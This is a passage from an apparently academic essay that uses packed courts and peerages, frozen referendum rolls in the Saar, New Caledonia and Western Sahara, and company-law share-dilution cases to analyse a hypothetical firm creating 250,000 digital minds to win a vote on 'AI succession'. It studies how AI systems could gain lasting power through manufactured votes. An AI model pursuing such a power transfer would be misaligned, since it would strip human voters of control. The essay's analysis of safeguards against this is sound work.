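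The opposition could not easily undo this. In December 2015 it won 112 of the Assembly's 167 seats, just enough for the two-thirds majority that the most important decisions required. The outgoing Assembly then appointed 13 more justices. The court suspended the election of three opposition members, which left the opposition short of two thirds. When the new Assembly seated them anyway, the court declared its acts void.

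### States

Each new American state gets two senators, at least one member of the House of Representatives and a vote on constitutional amendments. Congress can admit a state by ordinary law, but it cannot form one from an existing state's territory without that state's consent.

Nevada became the 36th state on 31 October 1864, eight days before a presidential election. It had perhaps 40,000 people, about a third of the usual number for one seat in the House. Republicans expected it to support Lincoln and the amendment abolishing slavery, and it did. Neither result depended on its support. Lincoln won by 212 electoral votes to 21, and without Nevada the amendment would still have reached the required three quarters of the states days later.

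In 1889 and 1890 Congress admitted North Dakota, South Dakota, Montana, Washington, Idaho and Wyoming. This raised the number of states from 38 to 44 and the number of Senate seats from 76 to 88, and all twelve new senators were Republicans. The six states together had about 1.2 million people, while New York alone had about six million. Republicans had wanted to admit the Dakota Territory as two states so that it would have four senators instead of two. But in 1896, after a dispute over silver money split the party, five of the six states voted for the Democratic candidate for president.

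*Pack the Union*, an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review in January 2020, proposed that Congress shrink the federal district to a core of government buildings and admit the 127 neighbourhoods of Washington, D.C. as separate states, with roughly 5,500 people each. The new states would support amendments to replace the Electoral College with a national popular vote, transfer the Senate's powers to a body that represented citizens equally, and stop small states from controlling future amendments.

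Ratification would need 133 of the 177 states, so the 127 new states would have to win over only six of the existing 50. They would also hold 254 of 354 Senate seats, more than the two thirds required to propose an amendment. Two thirds of the House would be harder to reach. If the House grew by one member for each new state, the 127 new members would still need the votes of 248 of the 435 existing members.

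The note aimed for equal representation, and the residents of Washington have a real grievance because they have no voting member in either house. But that grievance supports admitting one state. The number 127 comes from the requirements of the amendment rules and the number of neighbourhoods. The company's case is different because, if each of its 250,000 minds is a person, each has a separate claim.

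### What would still restrain a backer

The people in these cases were mostly using legal powers, and they were usually restrained by someone else who could refuse. William IV refused for nine days in 1832, and the Senate refused altogether in 1937. In the opening case nobody can refuse, because the company needs no permission to start up minds and the electoral office has to register every person who qualifies.

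A person offered a peerage could also refuse it. In a debate recorded in Hansard as *Creation of Peers*, Arthur Balfour, who led the opposition to Asquith, recalled that one man had turned down a peerage in 1711 because he understood peerages to be rewards for past services, not future ones. A company that creates digital minds to vote can design them without such scruples.

Steele thought that the prospect of disloyalty would restrain the Crown better than a cap, because a king who makes peers "makes perpetual Opponents of his Will and Power, if they shall think fit". Lincoln's justices and the western states support his view. In 1911 the Earl of Meath said he would welcome 500 or 1,000 new Liberal peers, since they would gradually come under Conservative influence. But disloyalty takes time to develop. The twelve peers of 1712 voted as Oxford wished on their first day, and the company needs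 its minds' votes in only one referendum. If digital minds sat in a parliament for years, they might well stop voting as their maker wished, unless it could edit or replace them. Venezuela's Assembly had a crude version of that power when it could annul appointments.

Fear of retaliation is harder to assess. The Marquess of Lansdowne, who led the Unionist peers, told the Lords in 1911 that it was unthinkable for one creation of 400 or more peers to be followed by a second from the other side, then a third and a fourth. The supply of plausible peers was limited, and the House would have become absurd. Digital minds remove that limit, so opponents of succession could answer a bloc of copies with their own within hours. This might deter a backer who expected to contest votes for decades, but not one who needed to win only once, if the result handed power to AI systems that never held another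 vote. In Venezuela, the opposition was still winning elections eleven years after the court changed, but the new justices prevented it from using the power it had won.

A backer might also get its way just by threatening to create minds, in which case there would be no new persons and nobody would have to decide whether to count them. The Earl of Plymouth warned in 1911 that threatening to create peers was far easier than creating them, so the House of Lords would face the threat again if it gave way once. Creating digital minds is also easy, which makes the threat more credible.

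But an electorate has less reason to give way than the Lords did. By abstaining, the peers kept new members out of their House, and in 1832 they also kept its veto. To avoid dilution, the humans in the opening case would have to let succession pass, giving up the power their votes were supposed to protect. At least 200,000 of them would also have to abstain, without a leader who could negotiate for them. A threat seems more likely to work on a small parliament bargaining over the terms of succession.

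### Breaking an unjust veto

Grey defended packing the Lords as a necessary check on their power. The Commons could refuse the Crown money, and the Crown could dissolve the Commons, but if nobody could add peers, a majority of the Lords could block everyone else forever, leaving the country under "an uncontrollable oligarchy". According to Hansard's *Parliamentary Reform Bill for England*, he called a mass creation of peers a great evil and thought it justified only to prevent a worse one, a collision between the two Houses when a new election was unlikely to change the makeup of the Commons. Lord Wharncliffe replied that no collision had happened yet and that Grey was acting on a guess.

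The Peel Web identifies a weakness in Grey's position. Ministers who create peers become "judge and jury in their own cause", whereas ministers who dissolve the Commons appeal to the voters. The Peel Web answers that the general election of 1831 had already given Grey a mandate for reform. Asquith went further, saying that voters had approved the principles of his bill in January 1910 and its details in December. Balfour denied that either election had been about the bill alone, and accused Asquith of using the bill to bring in Home Rule for Ireland without asking the voters.

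Balfour also argued that a bad chamber should be reformed by law and never packed with "hired voters". The principle is attractive, but in 1911 the Lords could veto any reform of the Lords. The threat to create peers removed that obstacle, and later governments have been able to follow Balfour's advice. An Act of March 2026 ended the right of the remaining hereditary peers to sit. The House of Lords Library counts 85 of them on the day the bill completed its final stages, including 44 Conservatives and four members of the governing Labour Party. Removing opponents can change a majority as effectively as adding supporters. But ministers negotiated with the opposition and gave life peerages to 29 of the 85, including 15 Conservatives, so the Conservatives lost 29 members from this group instead of all 44.

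Almost anyone who packs a court or chamber can say that its veto is unjust. Roosevelt had won a landslide, and Chávez had won elections too. The British governments had a stronger case because hereditary peers answered to nobody, elections had already shown what the voters wanted, and the threat to create peers made the government depend more on voters afterwards. Those who disliked the reforms of 1832 and 1911 could vote the ministers out, whereas packing the court in Venezuela made it harder to remove the government.

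A backer of AI succession could meet some of these conditions. Suppose 10 million humans govern 50 million digital minds that employers built for ordinary work, and the humans vote every year to keep them off the electoral roll. If the digital minds have their own wish to take part, the human-only electorate is blocking them much as the Lords blocked Grey. A sympathetic firm that found a lawful way to add just enough new voters to open the roll could then make Grey's argument. That argument would justify ending the exclusion, and the enlarged electorate could decide about succession without further help from the firm.

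The company with 250,000 minds, by contrast, cannot point to any wider electorate that had approved its proposal, which the incumbents were about to reject. Outside the incumbents, the human majority would have overridden only the wishes of the minds the company had made to win the vote.

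## Frozen electoral rolls in self-determination referendums

If the referendum on AI succession were open only to people who were on the roll when the government announced it, the company would gain no votes by starting up 250,000 minds afterwards. Negotiators have used this rule in disputed territories where a state could move its own people in before a vote on independence or a change of sovereignty. They limited the roll to people who had ties to the territory before a fixed date. Newcomers could keep their homes and most of their rights, but they could not vote on that decision. Officials mainly had to check when a person had arrived, and did not have to prove that anyone had moved in order to vote.

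### The Saar in 1935

The Treaty of Versailles put the Saar, a German coal-mining district on the French border, under League of Nations rule for fifteen years and gave its mines to France. The inhabitants would then choose between Germany, France and continued League rule. Under the treaty, everyone over 20 on polling day could vote if they had lived in the Saar on 28 June 1919, the day of the signing. Any miners and officials France brought in after that date would have no vote.

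The Saar voted on 13 January 1935. Turnout was about 98 per cent, and 90.7 per cent of voters chose Germany, 8.9 per cent the League and 0.4 per cent France. Thousands of former residents returned to vote, some from the United States. The campaign was far from free, because Hitler had ruled Germany for two years and his local supporters intimidated their opponents. Germans who had fled Hitler to the Saar had arrived too late to vote. But France accepted the result, and the margin was so wide that no plausible change to the roll would have reversed the outcome.

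Unlike later frozen rolls, the Saar's also did not exclude any adults born in the territory after the cut-off date. The vote took place fifteen and a half years after that date and the voting age was 20, so none of them were old enough to vote.

### New Caledonia's three rolls

France encouraged immigration to New Caledonia in the 1970s to outnumber Kanak nationalists. The territory's first referendum on independence, in 1987, was open to anyone with three years' residence. Most Kanak boycotted it, 98 per cent of voters chose to stay French, and the violence of the previous years resumed. Independence supporters and loyalists, who wanted to stay French, made peace in 1988. In the Nouméa Accord of 5 May 1998, the FLNKS, a coalition of Kanak independence parties, and the RPCR, then the main loyalist party, agreed with the French government to transfer powers to the territory gradually and to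 vote on independence after fifteen to twenty years.

Both parties campaigned for the accord, and on 8 November 1998 voters approved it by 72 per cent on a turnout of 74 per cent, according to a United Nations (2004) paper. Only people who had lived in New Caledonia since 6 November 1988 could take part. From 1999 the territory had three rolls:

| Roll | Used for | Who could be on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
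| General | French national, European and municipal elections | French citizens under the ordinary rules, which require at most six months' residence |
| Provincial | The provincial assemblies and the territory's Congress | People who qualified for the 1998 vote, people with ten years' residence, and some of their children |
| Referendum | Votes on independence | People who qualified for the 1998 vote, people with close ties through birth or a parent's birth, people with Kanak customary civil status, and anyone with 20 years' continuous residence by the end of 2014 |

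Loyalists thought the ten-year rule for provincial elections let anyone qualify by staying for ten years, whenever they had arrived, and France's Constitutional Council agreed in 1999. The FLNKS thought the accord had closed the roll to everyone who arrived after the 1998 vote.

### What the two rulings allowed

Twenty-one French citizens who could not vote in New Caledonia in 1998 complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, a panel of experts that monitors a treaty on civil and political rights. Most had lived there for less than ten years. Two had been born there but had spent part of the previous decade elsewhere. In *Ms. Marie-Hélène Gillot v. France* (2002), the committee found that France had not violated their rights.

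The Committee reasoned that the right to vote is not absolute, and that a state may treat people differently on objective and reasonable grounds for a legitimate purpose. It accepted that a vote on self-determination should consult the people "concerned" by the territory's future. It also noted France's worry that a mass vote by recent arrivals without strong ties could undermine the result. Length of residence was an objective measure of those ties that applied to people of every origin. People who failed the longer, 20-year test could still qualify through birth or family.

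The Committee said the restrictions were reasonable only if France applied them "strictly and solely" to votes in a self-determination process. It also took into account that the complainants could still vote in other elections, and that 20 of the 21 would qualify for the independence vote if they stayed. France conceded that a roll open to only one community, such as the Kanak, would not have been acceptable.

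The ten-year residence rule was harder to defend for provincial elections, because they choose people who make laws. Bruno Py, a law lecturer, moved to Nouméa in 1995 for a post that required him to live there, and in 1999 officials refused to register him for the provincial elections. In *Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights noted that he was subject to Congress's laws, including criminal laws with sentences of up to ten years in prison. The wait was also as long as two terms of Congress, and an Italian region with linguistic minorities had required only four years. The Court concluded that the ten-year rule "might appear disproportionate".

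The court unanimously upheld the ten-year test anyway, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories if the need is compelling. The test had helped to end a bloody conflict, and New Caledonia's status was "incomplete and provisional", a stage in a process of self-determination. This reasoning gets weaker the longer the provisional stage lasts.

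Py could have voted in provincial elections if he had stayed for ten years. In February 2007, France amended its constitution to adopt the FLNKS's reading, under which people who arrived after the 1998 vote could never join the provincial roll. Before the amendment, the secretary of an association of excluded voters, Christian Boyer, told New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ that the Py ruling had left open the possibility of freezing the electorate. But the Court had approved a long wait, which is a weaker restriction than a permanent bar.

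### Three votes on independence

| Date | For independence | Against | Turnout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 November 2018 | 43.3 per cent | 56.7 per cent | 81.0 per cent |
| 4 October 2020 | 46.7 per cent | 53.3 per cent | 85.7 per cent |
| 12 December 2021 | 3.5 per cent | 96.5 per cent | 43.9 per cent |

Both sides campaigned hard in the first two referendums. The restricted roll probably helped the independence side, since many of the excluded residents had come from mainland France, but independence still lost. This made the results harder for independence supporters to dismiss than the 1987 result.

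The agreed roll did not prevent a dispute over New Caledonia's third independence referendum in 2021. The FLNKS asked France to postpone the vote because many Kanak families were mourning relatives who had died of Covid-19. France refused, and most supporters of independence stayed at home. They do not recognise the result, so the two sides also disagree about whether the process that justified restricting the right to vote is over.

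### Opening the provincial roll

The French government told the European Court that the restrictions had excluded only 7.5 per cent of the electorate in 1998 and 1999. By 2023 the provincial roll left out about 19 per cent of the people on the general roll. In 2024 the government proposed to admit anyone with ten years' residence, which would have added roughly 25,000 voters.

Rioting broke out on 13 May 2024, while the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, was debating the bill. Fourteen people died in the months that followed. Emmanuel Tjibaou, a Kanak independence leader who became a deputy that July, later told one of its committees that the bill had triggered the uprising. The prime minister dropped the bill in October, as PINA's *New Caledonia’s controversial constitutional reform will not go ahead* (2024) reported. The proposed ten-year test was much the same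 as the one in force before 2007, but it provoked unrest because France was pushing it through against the FLNKS, to whom it had conceded the frozen roll.

In July 2025 negotiators from both sides signed an agreement at Bougival for a "State of New Caledonia" within France, with its own nationality and a wider electorate. The FLNKS withdrew in August after consulting its members. According to the French Senate's summary of the bill to carry out the agreement, voters on the restricted referendum roll would have had to approve the agreement, including its wider electorate, by 26 April 2026.

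That vote never took place. Devpolicy (2026), an Australian policy blog, recounts how Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu went ahead with the bill despite repeated warnings that he lacked the votes in parliament. The Senate passed it in February, but on 2 April the lower house rejected it by 190 votes to 107 on a motion from Tjibaou, according to Asia Pacific Report's *French National Assembly rejects New Caledonia’s constitutional reform* (2026). Left-wing parties and the far-right National Rally had said they would support the motion.

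Parliament had meanwhile postponed the provincial elections, originally due in 2024, three times. The Constitutional Council had ruled that they had to take place by 28 June 2026 (Sénat, 2026). With weeks to go, parliament made a smaller change, adding adults born in New Caledonia to the provincial roll. Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) counted 10,575 of them, who would join 181,000 existing voters. Tjibaou had told the committee that the FLNKS already accepted this proposal. The government also wanted to admit people married to voters for at least five years, but Enbata's *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) reports that this amendment failed by one vote.

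The elections went ahead on 28 June. Loyalists won the Southern Province, where about three quarters of the population lives, while supporters of independence kept the Northern Province and the Loyalty Islands. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *L'UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026) reports that in late August the UPM, a pro-independence party that had signed the Bougival agreement, said the agreement was over but still wanted to keep the proposed state and nationality for future talks. In November the French overseas minister said she would respect the local parties' choice not to resume talks before the president's term ends in 2027. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) adds that she still expected some changes to the organic law, which contains the rules for the rolls.

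### Western Sahara

In Western Sahara, Morocco and the Polisario Front, which wants independence, agreed on a cutoff date for the electoral roll but not on who had belonged to the territory on that date. Spain, the colonial power, counted about 74,000 indigenous Saharawi in a 1974 census. It withdrew over the next two years, and Morocco took over most of the territory and encouraged its own citizens to settle there. Polisario fought Morocco until a ceasefire in 1991. Both sides had accepted in principle a UN plan for a referendum in January 1992 on whether the territory would become independent or join Morocco. Only adults whom Spain had counted in 1974 would be able to vote, which excluded Moroccan settlers.

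Morocco argued that the census had missed nomads and Saharawi who had fled north during Spanish rule. This was partly true, but it also let Morocco propose tens of thousands of extra voters. In December 1991 the UN secretary-general widened the eligibility test to include close relatives of people in the census, people whose Saharawi fathers were born in the territory, and members of its tribes who had lived there for six years in a row, or twelve years in all, before December 1974. Polisario objected that these rules would admit people with little connection to Western Sahara.

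UN staff began interviewing applicants in 1994. Many had no papers, so the staff relied heavily on spoken testimony from tribal leaders put forward by the two sides. The work stopped in 1996 because of a dispute over certain tribes and resumed after new talks in 1997. By early 2000 the UN had interviewed 198,469 people and found 86,386 eligible. It had also received about 131,000 appeals, most from people it had rejected. If a third of these appeals had each added a voter, the roll would have grown by half.

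The secretary-general warned in 2000 that the appeals could take years, and that nobody could enforce the result if one side rejected it. In 2003 the UN envoy James Baker, a former US secretary of state, proposed a period of self-government followed by a referendum open to everyone who had lived in the territory since the end of 1999, including settlers. Polisario accepted the proposal and Morocco refused it, although settlers probably outnumbered Saharawi there by then. This suggests that Morocco was no longer willing to risk independence under any roll.

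The referendum has never taken place. The ceasefire broke down in 2020, and in October 2025 the UN Security Council called for talks based on Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty.

### Who pays for a freeze

A freeze excludes people who have lived in a place for much of their lives. Someone with no family ties to New Caledonia who moved there in January 1995 could not vote in the independence referendum of December 2021, after almost 27 years of residence, and someone who arrived in January 1999 still could not vote in the provincial elections of June 2026. These residents may have had no part in any plan to change the electorate, but the rule excludes them because it is too hard to distinguish them from people a government moved in for their votes.

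People born in New Caledonia have a stronger complaint, because they did not choose to move there. The rules were meant to protect the Kanak, but 4,145 of the people parliament added in 2026 had customary civil status, a legal status under Kanak custom, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale (2026). Nearly two fifths of the excluded were therefore probably Kanak themselves. One new voter told Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026) that they shouted for joy when they saw their name on the list.

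A frozen roll also excludes more young adults as time passes. The original test for Western Sahara limited the vote to people counted in Spain's 1974 census, so by 2026 every eligible voter was over 50, although younger people will live with the result for longest. The UN's wider test let in some relatives of those counted, but it made eligibility harder to check.

The choice of date can favour one side. New Caledonia's 1988 date kept everyone who had arrived during the immigration of the 1970s on the roll, so it stopped further packing without undoing the packing that had already happened. By 1983, many Kanak leaders had accepted that earlier settlers and their descendants should have a say. In Western Sahara, the 1974 date excluded all the settlers Morocco brought in later, which was fair to the Saharawi but left Morocco with little hope of winning unless it could reopen the list.

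### What makes a freeze defensible

Four features help to explain why some of these rolls were easier to defend than others.

| Roll | For one decision? | Agreed beforehand? | Stated end? | Test open to both sides? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saar, 1935 | Yes | Yes, by treaty | Yes, after 15 years | Yes |
| New Caledonia, referendums | Yes, with up to three votes | Yes | Yes, but its meaning is disputed | Yes |
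| New Caledonia, provincial elections after 2007 | No | Disputed | No | Not for later arrivals |
| Western Sahara | Yes | Only in principle | No date that held | Disputed |

The Human Rights Committee could accept a freeze for one decision because it leaves newcomers with their votes on everything else. When the same freeze applied to every provincial election, the people it excluded had no say in the taxes they paid or the criminal laws they had to obey. But a single decision can matter more than many ordinary elections, especially if it is irreversible. Independence, for example, might have changed the excluded residents' lives more than any budget.

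Rivals who agree on an electoral roll before they know who will win have a reason to check each other's proposals, but not to protect people neither side wants on the roll. The complainants in the UN case argued that the FLNKS and the RPCR, speaking for the Kanak and long-established Europeans, had made a deal at the expense of everyone else. The voters who approved the deal in 1998 had all lived in New Caledonia for at least ten years, so the people it excluded could not vote on it. Digital minds would be in a similar position if rival human parties drew up the roll.

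A stated end makes exclusion from the roll temporary only if both sides agree on what counts as the end. The treaty set a fixed number of years for the Saar. New Caledonia's process was to end with the third referendum at the latest, after which the parties would discuss what to do next. Five years after that referendum, they have not agreed on a new status, and the provincial roll is still closed to most newcomers.

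People should also be able to pass the test whatever their politics and origin, and officials should be able to check who passes. Residence on a given day in 1919 met this standard well, but tribal membership did not when it depended on what the tribe's leaders remembered after twenty years. In New Caledonia both residence and birth worked as tests, and birth was easier to widen because France could not create locally born adults on demand, just as Durham's corporation could not create freemen's sons.

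## Company law against issuing shares to keep control

Officials who enforce a frozen roll check when people arrived, but not why. In company law, judges ask why someone created new votes and can cancel them if the reason was improper.

Shareholders own a company and usually have one vote for each share. They elect directors, who run the business and can normally issue new shares to raise money. Suppose Ann owns 550,000 of a company's million shares. She wants to replace the directors, but all the other shareholders support them. Before the vote, the directors issue 100,001 new shares to a friend.

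| | Votes before | Votes after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 550,000 (55 per cent) | 550,000 (just under 50 per cent) |
| Other shareholders | 450,000 (45 per cent) | 450,000 (41 per cent) |
| The directors' friend | None | 100,001 (9 per cent) |

Ann has as many shares as before, but now she loses by one vote. The formula for copied minds gives the same number of new votes, because the directors start with 45 per cent of a million votes and need more than half. If the friend paid a fair price, Ann may be no poorer on paper, since the company now has the money. But she has lost control, and shares that carry control usually sell for more. The directors could have raised the same money without diluting her stake by offering the new shares to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings.

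Dilution can also take away a smaller shareholder's veto. The Privy Council case *Tianrui (International) Holding Company Ltd v China Shanshui Cement Group Ltd* (2024) concerned a Cayman Islands company in which some decisions needed 75 per cent of the votes. Tianrui held 28.16 per cent, enough to block those decisions, until the directors issued shares that cut its holding to 21.85 per cent. Tianrui alleged that the buyers were secretly working with its rivals.

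The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from several Commonwealth countries and British territories, ruled only on whether Tianrui could sue if its allegations were true. It held that any shareholder, however small its holding, can challenge an improper share issue that dilutes it. But shareholders have no right to be free of all dilution, and an issue that raises money the company needs can lawfully end someone's majority.

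### Why good faith is no defence

The English proper purpose rule allows directors to use a power only for the purposes it was given for. In *Hogg v Cramphorn Ltd* (1966), the Chancery Division applied the rule to directors who sincerely believed they were protecting their company. In 1963 an outsider offered to buy every share in Cramphorn, which ran 60 corn and seed shops. The directors and their relatives and friends held about 37,000 of its 126,181 shares. To stop the bid, the directors set up a trust for the employees, issued it 5,707 new shares with ten votes each, and lent it the company's money to pay for them. This gave their side about 94,000 of 183,000 votes, or 51 per cent.

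The judge held that the extra votes were invalid because the company's rules allowed only one vote per share. He also held that the issue itself was improper, whatever the directors believed. A summary of the case, *Hogg v Cramphorn Limited*, quotes his view that directors could not justify "arming ourselves or our party with sufficient shares to outvote the majority" by saying that the majority would harm the company. Directors nearly always think the company is better off with them in charge, so if their sincerity were enough, shareholders could rarely remove them. A backer's sincere belief in AI succession would also not justify creating digital minds to vote for it.

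The judge let the shareholders decide at a meeting where the trust could not vote its new shares, rather than cancelling those shares at once. They approved the issue, with one vote for each new share. This procedure avoids the regress in the boundary problem, because nobody disputed who had held shares before the contested issue. However, according to the Privy Council, a majority cannot ratify an issue meant to help it oppress a minority. By the same reasoning, a human majority could not justify adding digital minds to take away a human minority's veto.

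Unlike the directors in Hogg, who had their own jobs to protect, the directors in the Privy Council's *Smith (Howard) Ltd v Ampol Petroleum Ltd* (1974) had nothing personal to gain. Two shareholders, Ampol and Bulkships, together held about 55 per cent of an Australian company called Millers. Ampol offered $2.27 a share for the rest, and a rival, Howard Smith, announced an offer of $2.50. Howard Smith could not succeed while the two majority holders refused to sell, so Millers' directors sold Howard Smith 4.5 million new shares. This increased the total number of shares by about half and cut the majority's holding to 36.6 per cent.

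Millers needed money, and the directors had sized the issue to meet that need. Four of them testified that raising money was their only purpose. After a 28-day trial, the judge did not believe them, because the need was not yet critical and Millers normally borrowed instead of issuing shares. He found that their main purpose was to dilute the majority, and he cancelled the issue. The Privy Council agreed. It held that because shareholders choose the directors, directors must not use their power to issue shares purely for "destroying an existing majority, or creating a new majority".

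The precedent is an imperfect fit for a company that makes digital minds. Directors hold their power on behalf of others and must use it for them, whereas the electorate never entrusted anyone with a power to create citizens. The precedent would better fit a government that registered 250,000 new minds to win a referendum, because a government holds its power over the electoral roll on the public's behalf.

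### When directors have several reasons

Judges usually ask what the directors' primary purpose was, but directors may not have ranked their reasons at the time. In the UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), Lord Sumption proposed asking instead whether the directors would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. Lord Hodge agreed with him, but the other three judges left the point open.

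This test helps in the case of the firm that picks a design for its digital accountants because of their politics. The firm would have made 250,000 accountants anyway, but without the improper purpose it might have picked another design. Proving that it would have is harder than the task in Howard Smith, where the judge could compare the directors' testimony with the company's finances.

Eclairs concerned suspending existing votes rather than creating new ones. JKX's directors suspected that two shareholders, who together held 39 per cent, were secretly working together to take over the company. The directors had a power to suspend the votes of shareholders who gave false answers about such arrangements, and used it days before the annual meeting, mainly so that their own resolutions would pass. Their suspicion was reasonable, but the court ruled against them because the power existed to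 obtain information, not to win votes. An electoral office would be abusing its power in the same way if it suspended digital minds' registrations to defeat succession while claiming to be checking their papers.

### The Delaware cases

Judges in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, have also dealt with directors who create votes by issuing shares. In *Condec v. Lunkenheimer* (1967), a bidder was about to gain a majority of the shares in a valve maker. The valve maker's directors issued new shares to a friendly company in exchange for some of that company's shares. The exchange raised no cash and kept the bidder below half. The court cancelled the new shares.

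The Delaware Supreme Court's *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.* (2023) reviews two later cases in which directors interfered with elections without issuing shares. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971), the directors moved the annual meeting to an earlier date and a more remote place to hinder their opponents. Their only real defence was that the law allowed it. The court restored the original date, saying that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". The same principle answers a backer who points out that starting up digital minds broke no rule.

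In *Blasius v. Atlas* (1988), Atlas had seven directors and its rules allowed fifteen. A shareholder, Blasius, asked the other shareholders to elect eight new directors, who would have formed a majority. The existing board quickly added two directors of its own, leaving only six places. The judge accepted that the directors honestly thought Blasius's plan could bankrupt Atlas, but he ruled against them. He held that directors who interfered with an election needed a "compelling justification", and that believing they knew better than the shareholders did not qualify.

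Judges rarely found a justification compelling enough, so the outcome was usually clear once they applied the Blasius standard. Coster replaced it with a more flexible test, under which directors who interfere in an election or a contest for control must prove two things:

1. They faced a real threat to an important interest of the company, and their motives were proper and not selfish.
2. Their response was reasonable and went no further than necessary. It also must not have deprived shareholders of an effective vote or pressured them to vote a particular way.

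Marion Coster and Steven Schwat each owned half of UIP, a property services company. They could not agree on directors, so Coster asked a court to appoint a custodian with full control of the company. The appointment would have let clients end many of UIP's most important contracts. The board then sold new shares to Peter Bonnell, a senior executive to whom it had long promised a stake. Each of the three now owned a third, so Coster could no longer block decisions alone, and there was no deadlock for a custodian to resolve.

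The court upheld the issue because the threat to the contracts was real, the company needed to keep Bonnell, and Coster's late husband had supported giving him a stake. It also noted that Bonnell had disagreed with Schwat before and could side with Coster in future. The ruling was generous to the board, because the trial judge had found that weakening Coster's position was one of the board's main motives. The price is also open to question. The board valued the whole company at $123,869 and charged Bonnell $41,289.67, while Coster had obtained a valuation of $7.3 million, but the trial judge found the price fair.

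The company's 250,000 minds would probably fail this test. Losing a referendum is not a threat that justifies interference, and opponents of succession would have no realistic chance of persuading minds built to support it. A bloc of digital workers would be more likely to pass if an employer needed them for its business and they were free to vote either way.

Later in 2023, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the test to rules about nominating directors, according to Potter Anderson's *2023 Year in Review*. The state's Supreme Court took the same approach on appeal in 2024. Delaware changed its company statute in 2025 to protect some conflicted deals from challenge, but left this test in place.

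### Splitting shares to win a headcount

Splitting shares among many people is closer to copying minds than issuing shares is, because it works only where each holder counts once. This is partly the case in a scheme of arrangement, under which shareholders can vote to sell the whole company and bind those who disagree. English law requires approval by holders of 75 per cent of the shares voted and by a majority of the holders who vote, however many shares each has. The second requirement, called the headcount test, protects small shareholders, but someone can get round it by giving a few shares each to hundreds of friends.

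| | PCCW, 2009 | Dee Valley, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of the splitting | To pass a buyout | To block a takeover |
| Holders for and against, counting everyone | 1,404 to 859 | 363 to 466 |
| Holders for and against, without the disputed votes | Fewer than 604 to 859 | 363 to 32 |
| Share of the stock voted that was in favour | 83 per cent | 87 per cent |

PCCW was a Hong Kong telecoms company whose main shareholders wanted to buy out everyone else. Lam's *Whither Headcount Test in Scheme Privatisations of Hong Kong-listed Companies?* describes how 500,000 shares went to 494 people in lots of 1,000 before the vote on the buyout. The Securities and Futures Commission, the city's financial regulator, interviewed 91 witnesses and analysed more than 6,000 voting records. It counted more than 800 votes in favour that came from share splitting and similar arrangements, according to its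 *Court of Appeal publishes ruling in PCCW case* (2009).

The first judge approved the buyout because no rule in Hong Kong prohibited splitting. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed her decision. It called vote manipulation a form of dishonesty and said it could not be sure that the vote was fair. It also held that splitting defeated the purpose of the headcount test and that no specific ban was necessary. In Lam's summary of the ruling, if courts allowed splitting, every side would register shares in the names of willing helpers and the result would mean nothing. Both sides in a vote on AI succession face the same temptation to add voters when they can copy digital minds.

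Dee Valley, a Welsh water company, had agreed to a takeover by its larger neighbour, Severn Trent. *Dee Valley Group plc*, by Erskine Chambers, whose barristers represented all sides, reports that an employee named Cashmore bought shares for £8,420 and gave one each to 443 people. This increased the number of shareholders by about half, at £19 per new voter. The chairman refused to count their votes, almost all of which were against the takeover, and the court supported him.

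The new shareholders in Dee Valley were real people, and more than 300 of them said they were worried about their own or a relative's job, or about customers, suppliers or the local community. Cashmore said he had offered shares to anyone who wanted a say and had not told them how to vote. The court held that share splitting was objectionable even if those involved were sincere. Simmons & Simmons' *An attempt to defeat a scheme of arrangement by splitting shares fails* (2017) gives the other main reason, that people voting at a scheme meeting must aim to benefit the shareholders as a whole. The judge inferred that the new shareholders had not considered this.

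The duty to vote for the benefit of shareholders does not carry over to a referendum, where citizens may vote in their own interests. Company law does not give workers a vote on a takeover just because they fear losing their jobs, whereas the all-affected and all-subjected principles would give the company's digital minds a vote because they have a stake in the outcome. The court's concern about manipulation carries over better, since counting votes serves no purpose if one party can create as many voters as it likes.

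Judges have sometimes counted split votes. In *Pender v Lushington* (1877), a company's rules capped each shareholder's votes, and a large shareholder avoided the cap by registering shares in other people's names. The court ordered the company to count those people's votes. Cashmore's side relied on this case in Dee Valley, but the judge distinguished an ordinary company meeting from one that a court had ordered.

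Erskine Chambers warns that the ruling does not give chairmen a general power to reject small shareholders. It considers three facts most important: the register grew by half at once, the growth came just before the meeting, and the new members had almost no money at stake. The judge thought it would not usually be appropriate to question voters about their motives, but a chairman could draw conclusions from evidence like this. An electoral office could look for a similar sudden increase before a referendum. The company's bloc would resemble the new shareholders in size and timing, but its minds would have their whole future at stake.

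Hong Kong later dropped the headcount test for takeovers of its own companies, and Slaughter and May reports that Hong Kong's appeal court has corrected a judge who applied the test by mistake. England has kept the test. Without a headcount, splitting a shareholding achieves nothing, because 500,000 shares carry the same number of votes when 494 people hold them.

### Cancelling shares and silencing persons

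When a court cancels a share issue, the company can return the buyer's money. Howard Smith lost its new shares, but its business was unchanged and it could still bid for Millers. Cancellation doesn't harm the shares themselves, because they have no interests. No precedent about shares could justify deleting 250,000 minds to correct a referendum, because that would kill 250,000 persons.

The remedy in Dee Valley was gentler. The 443 people lost their votes on one decision but kept their shares, for which Severn Trent was due to pay £18.25 each. An electoral office could likewise exclude the new minds from one referendum and protect them in every other way. But the minds would still lose much more than Cashmore's friends did. The friends could still vote for the politicians who regulate water companies, whereas the minds might have no other say in who governs them.

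Timing also matters more in a referendum on succession, because a court might be unable to reverse the transfer of power once AI systems held it. In company law, an improper share issue is valid until a court cancels it, and the court may be unable to cancel shares that someone later bought without knowing about the problem. English judges have sometimes stopped directors before they issued the shares, as in *Fraser v Whalley* (1864), where the directors wanted to prevent their own removal. A challenge to manufactured votes would likewise need to succeed before the transfer.

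### Founders with extra votes

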